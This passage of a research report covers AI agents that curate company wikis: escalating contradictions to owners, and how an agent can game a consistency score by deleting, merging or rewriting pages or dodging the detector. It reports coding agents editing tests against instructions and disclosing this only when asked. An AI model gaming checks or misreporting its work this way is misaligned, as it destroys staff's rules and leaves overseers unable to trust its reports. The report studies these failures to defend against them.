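In the last three rows, the review costs more than it saves. The rates come from other kinds of work, so they can't be used to predict how finance would handle a question about meals. But they show that a company can't assume a value for *q* just because a qualified person approves the proposals. It can measure *q* by occasionally including a proposal it knows is wrong, provided nobody can publish the result. Owners who approve without reading also don't learn about the conflict, so *V* disappears too.

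### Too many questions

Each escalation can reduce the attention people give to the next one. Hospitals have studied this problem for years because their software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of recommended care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years.

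Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and response rates to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. So getting several alerts at once and seeing the same alert again may tire people more than the amount of work does.

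The study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Acceptance also doesn't measure whether clinicians responded correctly, because many of the alerts may have deserved to be ignored. But a curation agent can easily avoid repetition. If 12 pages repeat the disputed allowance, the agent should send finance one question with 12 links, and shouldn't send it again every time it scans the wiki.

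Ranking alerts by seriousness may help. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings 54.2%, and its reminders 0.99%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level may explain only part of the difference. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that only single-site studies have shown tiered alerts to be feasible. The safest lesson for a company is that a low-priority reminder is close to no review at all, so the agent shouldn't treat a contradiction as reviewed because it sent a reminder.

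Timing and relevance matter too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. A finance manager closing the monthly accounts may dismiss a question about the sales wiki just as quickly. Unless someone could come to harm, the agent can hold the question until a time the manager has set aside for such questions.

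### What to put in an escalation

A good escalation allows the owner to decide without searching for the documents, and tells them what will happen in the meantime. For the meal allowance, it could read:

> **Which daily meal allowance applies to trips to France from January 2026?** The finance policy (approved March 2023, owner: finance) gives 60 euros. The sales wiki page (edited January 2026, owner: sales) gives 75. The finance director wrote in November 2025: "we are moving to 75 in the new year." A search of the approval records found no decision on this. About 20 sales staff use the wiki page, and at 30 travel days each, the difference is 9,000 euros a year. Finance has paid claims at 60 euros since January. Could you choose 60, 75 or another amount, with a start date, by 24 March? If finance has not approved an increase, the proposed change is to correct the sales page to 60. Until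 finance decides, staff should claim 60 euros under the approved policy. If there is no reply by 24 March, the question goes to the chief financial officer and both pages stay unchanged.

The message links to both passages so the owner can read them in context. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to automated advice more when it is harder to check. It also reports that explanations don't consistently prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A link to the policy is therefore more useful than a paragraph from the agent arguing for 60.

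The proposal comes after the evidence because an owner who first read "correct the sales page to 60" might accept it before noticing the director's message. For a high-stakes decision, the agent could withhold its proposal until the owner has chosen a figure.

The message also asks for a choice instead of approval, because a question that requires a figure and a start date is harder to answer without thinking. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, though plans may contain more to object to.

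The agent must not treat a missed deadline as approval. If it changes the sales page because nobody replied by 24 March, it has made the decision it was supposed to escalate. Sending the question to someone more senior avoids this, and the interim answer keeps staff from guessing in the meantime.

When the change is complex, the owner needs to see its effects as well as its wording. *Diviner* (2026) describes software that diagnoses faults in large computing systems and proposes updates to its own operational knowledge. Before approving an update, the owner sees the exact changes, the evidence for them, a comparison on past cases and any results that got worse. Each approved update has a version number and can be reversed. A company could similarly ask its AI assistant twenty common travel questions before and after an edit, then show finance which answers changed.

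### An ordered procedure

The agent can work through a contradiction in five steps:

1. **Scope.** Check whether both statements apply to the same subject, people and dates. If they don't, make the scope clear on the page and stop.
2. **Replacement.** Look for a record that someone entitled to do so has replaced one statement with the other. If there is one, record the dates, update any copies and log the edits.
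3. **Authority.** Find out who can decide the matter and whether either statement records their decision. If the answer is unclear, or two equal authorities disagree, send the question to someone who can settle it.
4. **Stakes.** If the authority is clear, estimate the cost of a wrong choice for everyone it would affect and for as long as it would last. Escalate if (*q* − *p*)*L* + *V* exceeds *c*.
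5. **Reversibility.** Before any edit, check that the company could undo it. If it couldn't, choose a milder edit or ask a person.

The agent checks scope and replacement first because they can remove a conflict without using anyone's time. It checks authority before stakes because a small sum doesn't give it the right to set a rule. When nobody has made the decision, the stakes affect how urgently the agent asks, and a trivial question can go on the owner's monthly list.

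The table applies the procedure to three variants of the allowance case. In the first, a December 2025 finance circular raises the rate to 75 euros from 1 January, but other pages still give 60. The second has no circular or message, and a two-week-old sales page links to the policy but gives its rate as 65. The third uses the original documents, with the director's message and no approval.

| Step | Finance circular | Miscopied figure | No recorded decision |
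|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Same trips from 1 January | Same trips | Same trips |
| Replacement | The circular amends the meal rate | None | None found |
| Authority | Finance issued the circular | Finance; the page only repeats its policy | Finance, but it may not have decided |
| Stakes | Already settled by finance | 5 euros a day for 12 days, or 60 euros | 9,000 euros a year |
| Reversibility | The log keeps the old figures | The log keeps the old figure | Either edit could hide the evidence |
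| Action | Update the copies to 75 and keep 60 for earlier trips | Correct the page to 60 and note the change | Ask finance and leave both figures in place |

In the second variant, the link to the policy makes the agent's choice fairly safe. If *p* is 0.97 and *q* is 0.98, a review would save 0.01 × 60 = 0.60 euros, far less than the 40 euros it costs. The agent doesn't need to ask finance separately about a typing error, but it still discloses the correction on the page because the correction concerns payments.

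In the third variant, the agent sends finance the message above and adds a dispute marker to both pages. If recent claims show that the sales team already receives 75 euros, the agent asks finance privately first and leaves out the interim instruction and the markers.

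## How an agent can look consistent by deleting, merging or rewriting documents

An agent that edits a company's documents can get a perfect score on a consistency metric, which measures how few contradictions a collection contains, without settling any of the questions the documents disagree on. It can simply delete the conflicting statements. This is a problem because a consistency metric is the obvious choice for a company that wants to measure the agent's work.

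### Four ways to reach a perfect score

The score is the share of documents in which a detector finds no contradiction with any other document. A collection of 1,000 documents with 40 contradictory pairs, and no document in more than one pair, would score 92%, because 80 documents contradict another. The table compares four edits with the honest response.

| What the agent does | Documents left | Score | Effect on the collection |
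|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes one document of each pair | 960 | 100% | 40 documents disappear, with everything else they contained |
| Merges each pair into one page with the line "allowances vary" | 960 | 100% | Neither figure survives |
| Narrows scopes until nothing overlaps | 1,000 | 100% | Staff get limits and exceptions that nobody decided |
| Rewrites one text to match the other | 1,000 | 100% | The pages agree, perhaps on the wrong figure |
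| Marks all 40 disputes and asks the owners | 1,000 | 92% until owners reply | Nothing is missing |

The agent that does the right thing gets the lowest score.

Deleting a document also removes its undisputed statements. If each of the 40 deleted documents held 20 statements and only one was in dispute, the agent has removed 800 statements, 760 of which contradicted nothing. If 12 of those documents held valid exceptions, like the Swiss addendum, the detector was wrong to flag those pairs. The score still rises to 100%, and 12 groups of staff lose a rule that applied to them.

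The other edits treat the 12 exceptions differently. "Allowances vary" is hard to object to because it is true, but an employee in Zurich can't use it to claim 90 euros. Narrowing the scope is the correct repair for these 12 pairs, since the general rule only needs the words "except in Switzerland". For the other 28 pairs, the same edit invents an exception, such as "75 euros for sales staff, 60 for everyone else", which looks like a decision by finance although finance never made it. If the agent overwrites one document in each pair at random to match the other, it will erase about six of the exceptions and turn the other six into general rules, perhaps giving the whole company 90 euros a day.

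Formal measures of inconsistency have the same weakness. *Measuring Inconsistency in Declarative Process Specifications* (2022) sets out properties that researchers want from such measures. One is monotony, which means that adding statements can never lower the inconsistency value, so deleting them can never raise it. The paper also describes a repair measure, which counts the fewest statements that someone would have to remove to restore consistency. These measures are reasonable ways to describe how inconsistent a collection is, but they make poor targets because they don't measure what is lost when statements are deleted.

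If a consistency score divides by the size of the collection, an agent can also improve it by adding documents. *Merging and Evolution of Data Bases* (2026) defines relative inconsistency as total inconsistency divided by the size of the structure, and treats consistency as improving when that ratio falls. For a collection of 1,000 documents with 40 contradictions, a similar ratio is 0.04. An agent that adds 1,000 pages that contradict nothing halves it to 0.02 without repairing anything. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019) leaves for future work the trade-off between reducing inconsistency and losing information, and suggests the researchers Grant and Hunter's concept of information loss as a starting point.

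An agent can also exploit gaps in the contradiction detector. The system by Mantravadi and colleagues skips sentences of fewer than ten words, so an agent could hide a contradiction from it by splitting a long sentence into ones too short to be checked.

An agent can also look consistent by refusing new information. Miteski warns that if a wiki's intake step rejects every entry that contradicts a protected page, opposing evidence can never build up and the page can never change. A company with such a filter would reject a finance circular raising the allowance to 75 euros because the figure already on file is 60 euros. To prevent this, Miteski's design forbids the intake step from reading the wiki.

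### Gaming, accidents and honest clean-up

Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarised as saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In a wiki that only people maintain, a low number of contradictions may well indicate careful upkeep, because people often remove a contradiction by finding the right answer. Once an agent is trying to lower that number, a low count is much weaker evidence of careful upkeep.

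In AI research, specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving its purpose. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. Measured consistency can become an agent's objective when developers use the consistency score as a training reward, a manager tells the agent to bring contradictions down to zero, or software sends the agent's work back until a check passes. A team that tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the best score is also optimising for that score, and may end up with the instructions that cause the most deletions.

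The same edit can have quite different explanations. Suppose an agent deletes a wiki page about meals:

- **Gaming.** The deletion raises the score, and that is why the agent chose it.
- **Accidental damage.** The agent tried to merge the page with another and lost its contents.
- **Honest clean-up.** The page was an old copy of a rule that finance had replaced, and the agent checked this first.

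The maintainers can investigate by running the agent on two copies of the collection, with the consistency target in its instructions for only one. If the agent deletes far fewer pages without the target, the target was probably driving the deletions. Accidental losses should be about the same in both runs. If the deletions were honest clean-up, the log should contain evidence for each one. Comparing the two runs can't detect a habit the model learned in training, because the habit would appear in both.

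Nobody seems to have published a test of whether agents game a consistency score on a document collection, and there is no direct evidence that they do. The closest field data come from *SEAM* (2026), which describes a shared memory for a local community. An agent regularly reviewed the pages it had distilled from people's posts and kept notes on its work. It recorded 251 repairs, 27 merges, 297 decisions to leave something alone and 185 statements of uncertainty, so it left things alone slightly more often than it repaired or merged them. This is encouraging, but the study wasn't a test of gaming, and we can't tell from an agent's notes whether its repairs were correct.

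### Coding agents and tests they cannot honestly pass

The best evidence of gaming comes from programming, where agents sometimes satisfy the automated tests without doing the work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In some tasks it altered the expected result of one test, and in others it added a test that conflicted with an existing one. Agents were instructed to follow the specification, so any agent that passed the tests had broken its instructions.

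A coding agent whose tests contradict its specification faces a problem close to that of a curation agent. It has been told that the specification has authority, but its score depends on the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic, multi-file tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but only 2.9% of simpler tasks with one altered test. Some models mostly edited the tests, against explicit instructions, while others more often wrote code that passed the tests without meeting the specification.

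Zhong and colleagues also varied the working conditions:

| Change | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (simpler tasks, conflicting tests) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The option to flag a task is a form of escalation, and the large drop suggests that some agents game a check partly because they have no acceptable way to stop. But the option reduced gaming much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also had less effect on the realistic tasks, where GPT-5 still passed 54% under the stricter instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones. The feedback result is a reason to be careful with repair loops that send an agent's work back until a check passes.

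These rates can't be applied to document collections, because the models date from 2025 and the tasks left no honest way to pass, whereas a curation agent can usually ask a document's owner. In a small follow-up on the simpler kind of task, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. The models admitted what they had done when asked for a report, but almost never otherwise. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that such attempts are rare on easy problems and that more models make them on harder ones. If curation is similar, an agent may handle simple conflicts, such as old phone numbers, honestly and be most likely to take a shortcut on the conflicts that need a person.

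*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways coding agents can pass a check illegitimately, including by changing whatever is used to judge correctness, such as tests or expected outputs. A software team can lock the test files, but document collections are more exposed to this problem. A consistency check compares the pages with one another, and the agent edits those same pages, so every edit also changes the test.

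### Damage without gaming

In DELEGATE-52, an editing test by Laban and colleagues that covers 52 professional fields, the three leading models lost about a quarter of the content over 20 edits. This is strong evidence that agents damage documents, but not that they game scores.

The score compares the final document with the original, so a model that returned every file unchanged would have scored 100%. But the models did try to make the edits, and lost content in the process. GPT 5.4, acting as judge, classified 12,409 editing steps and found that the model being tested had carried out all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, and in 82.3% of the steps with the worst scores.

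The result could change if developers trained models on this score. Laban and colleagues warn that a model might then learn to leave documents alone, or to attach copies of the originals so that it could easily restore them.

A few large failures, pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Over 20 edits, 55.2% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one such failure, as did 38.1% of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. A company that spot-checks a few edits could easily miss these failures.

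Merging, splitting and classifying were harder for models than local changes, and curation agents routinely merge documents. When weaker models failed, they mostly dropped content, while leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A consistency metric detects both problems poorly, because a missing exception leaves nothing to compare and a wrong figure shows up only if another page still has the right one.

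Repeated merging can also remove the conditions that make a rule correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could solve without notes. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised those lessons after each puzzle. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

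The model had grouped cases that didn't belong together and had dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. A curation agent that repeatedly merges pages on allowances could likewise drop a condition such as "staff in Switzerland". When agents could choose between keeping the original cases and summarising them, they kept the originals by default and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. The tests used puzzles rather than company rules, but the result supports keeping the source documents.

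### The Error Book in LLM-Wiki

*Retrieval as Reasoning* describes a system called LLM-Wiki that builds a wiki from source documents and repairs it with a record called the Error Book. The repair loop has five stages:

1. **Discover.** After each batch of documents, software looks for structural errors such as broken links, while a language model looks for unsupported facts and contradictions.
2. **Attribute.** The system traces each error to its cause.
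3. **Constrain.** It writes a rule against that cause, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index.
4. **Inject.** It adds all open rules to the instructions for the next batch.
5. **Verify and close.** It periodically rechecks the affected pages and closes an entry if the error no longer appears.

Code repairs links and formatting after every batch, and a language model periodically repairs the content. At the end, the two alternate for three rounds to bring the wiki towards what the paper calls a "stable state".

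The loop improves answers. Without it, the system's F1 score on three sets of questions fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points. Testing the answers gives some protection against gaming, because an agent that deleted pages freely would probably score worse. But the agent's record of closed errors could still make the wiki look better than it is.

An entry in the Error Book closes when the error no longer appears. If two pages give the allowance as 60 and 75 euros, the entry closes whether the model found finance's decision or just deleted one of the sentences. The system detects contradictions by sampling, and they make up only 1.9% to 7.3% of the errors it finds. In the collection with 40 contradictory pairs, a sample might catch ten. If the model deletes a sentence from each of those pairs, the Error Book will show all ten as closed, although nobody has established which statements were correct and the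 other 30 contradictions remain.

None of the seven error types covers the loss of a valid exception, and one of them, "unsupported facts", might cause it. The research team may really have permission to book its own flights, but if the wiki page doesn't link to the ticket in which finance agreed, the agent may remove the permission as unsupported.

The results suggest that LLM-Wiki loses some detail. On questions that one document could answer, it scored 76.0%, compared with 78.3% for a rival system, HippoRAG 2. The paper explains that the wiki pages condense their sources and sometimes omit fine details. On questions that needed at least four documents, LLM-Wiki scored higher, with 55.4% to HippoRAG 2's 46.5%. An organisation may accept that trade-off for general knowledge, but exceptions to rules are often fine details in a single document. LLM-Wiki does keep its source documents, so someone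 can recover what the pages leave out. These results don't show that the system games its own checks, only that keeping a wiki stable is a different goal from keeping it correct.

### Measures that are harder to game

Better measures also check whether the useful content survived and whether the right person made the decision. The table shows five such measures for the agent that deleted one document from each of the 40 pairs, assuming the collection originally held 60 valid exceptions.

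| Measure | Result after the deletions | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the collection could answer before and after | Some answers disappear | Protect only the passages that the questions cover |
| Planted conflicts with known answers | About half right, if it deleted at random | Recognise the planted conflicts and take care only with those |
| Conflicts closed by an owner's decision | 0 of 40 | Send owners only easy questions, or split one conflict into many |
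| Exceptions preserved | 48 of 60, or 80% | Keep every exception, including expired ones, or move them where nobody looks |
| Contradictions closed, minus a charge for deletions | −40 points | Empty a page without deleting it, or do nothing |

**Questions before and after.** Somebody writes questions from the collection before the agent starts and keeps them secret. The questions need to target exceptions and rarely read pages, because a random selection would probably miss the losses. In a collection of 20,000 statements, 200 random questions about one statement each would have only an 11% chance of covering at least one of the 12 lost exceptions. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional check of this kind. After an agent stores new material, the system asks a factual question about it and triggers a repair if it can't be answered from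 the agent's memory. This catches a poor record of new material, but not the loss of an old exception.

*KC-Bench* (2026) inserts a conflict into an environment that had none, so the researchers know what the agent should notice. In some tasks an agent fails if it acts on an outdated record despite contrary evidence, and the scoring allows for several safe resolutions. A company's test should include valid exceptions, where both statements should stay, and conflicts that only an owner can settle. Otherwise, an agent that always chooses one statement over the other could score well. The pages with planted conflicts should also look ordinary, because some models in *Coding or Cheating?* recognised that they were in a test environment.

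The number of decisions made by owners directly measures what the company wants, but it can become a count of careless approvals. The company should count each disputed question once, and also report how many difficult conflicts are still open and how long they have been open.

To test whether an agent preserves exceptions, a person lists them in advance and looks for each one afterwards with the search that staff use. The list should include some expired exceptions that the agent ought to retire, so that an agent that keeps everything doesn't get a perfect score.

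The −40 in the table is a score that gives one point for each contradiction closed and subtracts 0.1 points for each statement removed (40 − 0.1 × 800 = −40). An agent that closed 15 contradictions by removing 15 outdated sentences would score 13.5, and one that did nothing would score zero. The 0.1 is arbitrary, but there is evidence for including some penalty.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) tested what happens when software labels facts as current or outdated and deletes those labelled outdated before a model answers questions. With correct labels, deletion raised the accuracy of three models by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points. With the least reliable labels, it lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points.

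Vinayaka then separated the two kinds of labelling error, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with deleting nothing.

| Error rate | Errors that kept outdated facts | Errors that deleted current facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Wrongly deleting a fact therefore did more harm than wrongly keeping one. The facts were short and artificial, such as where somebody lives, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to company rules. But a company can copy the study's next step, which was to test deletion on one set of questions and then use it on another set only where it had helped. With this rule, 65.5% of answers were correct, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting.

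Keeping everything wasn't always safe either. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Vinayaka kept all the facts and labelled each one as current or outdated. When too many labels were wrong, the model did worse than with no labels. A wrong "superseded" banner could mislead wiki readers in the same way.

A company should use several of these measures together and keep at least one out of the agent's instructions and training. If the company starts using that measure to choose between versions of the agent, Goodhart's law will apply to that measure too.

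### Immutable sources, staged edits and full history

Some safeguards limit the damage whether an agent is gaming a score or making mistakes. The simplest is to prevent the agent from changing the source documents, as in Karpathy's design. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) puts this rule in the agent's instructions, which define the raw layer as read-only and require all changes to be made in the wiki. An instruction alone is weak protection, because models in ImpossibleBench edited tests after being told not to, so a company should enforce the rule with file permissions.

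Fu and colleagues combine immutable sources with staged edits. Their agent writes topic pages from records of past conversations. Each edit waits in a separate area while the software checks that the sources are unchanged, that every reference and link points to something that exists, and that the dates and page structure are valid. If the edit fails, the old version stays in place.

In tests, the full system answered 88.96% of 1,540 questions about long conversations correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.04% without access to the topic pages, which hold the agent's own summaries, and to 80.32% without access to the sources, so the sources contributed more than the summaries.

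Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can't guarantee that the content is correct or complete. An edit that deletes the Swiss addendum and repairs every link to it would presumably pass. A company could add a check that lists every figure, condition and exception an edit would remove from the collection, and could pause any run that deletes more than a few documents until a person has reviewed it. The 12 exceptions would still exist while the 40 deletions waited in the staging area.

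*MELD* (2026), a method for merging the memories of several AI agents, avoids destructive merges by keeping the old claim and adding a link to record that another has superseded it. A later correction only needs another link. In the reported tests, MELD wrongly merged distinct claims at a rate of 1.3% and missed none of eight real contradictions, but with so few contradictions, the true miss rate could still be about 30%. According to the paper, the system also can't detect a silent error on its own.

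A full history has the same limit, because people restore a page only after someone notices that it is missing or wrong. Lost answers and exceptions therefore have to be measured regularly, even if every edit is reversible.

### Duties to keep records

A company may have a legal duty to keep the documents that an agent deletes to improve its score. Fu and colleagues list retention policies among the requirements for a practical system, but the legal duties vary by country, industry and document type.

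Some record-retention laws apply directly to old policies. US health privacy regulations under HIPAA require hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations to keep their written privacy and security policies for six years from the date each policy was created or last in effect, whichever is later. An agent that deletes a superseded policy because it contradicts the new one could put a hospital in breach. German law requires businesses to keep commercial letters for six years and many accounting records for longer.

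In the United States, a company that reasonably expects to be sued also has to preserve relevant evidence, and courts can penalise it if it loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. If a researcher disputes a rejected travel claim, the wiki page about flight bookings may be evidence, even if finance considers it wrong. Knowingly destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. A routine clean-up would normally lack that intent, but a company would still have to explain why its software rewrote the documents.

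The agent therefore needs read-only access to the retention period for each type of document and to a list of records under legal hold. Nobody may alter or delete these records while a dispute is open. If the agent can't find a document's retention period, it should leave the document in place or move it to an archive that keeps the full text.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. An organisation couldn't comply if nobody could ever change its source store. "Immutable" should therefore mean that the agent can't alter the sources, while an authorised person can still delete personal data when the law requires it. The log should record who authorised the deletion and why, without repeating the data.
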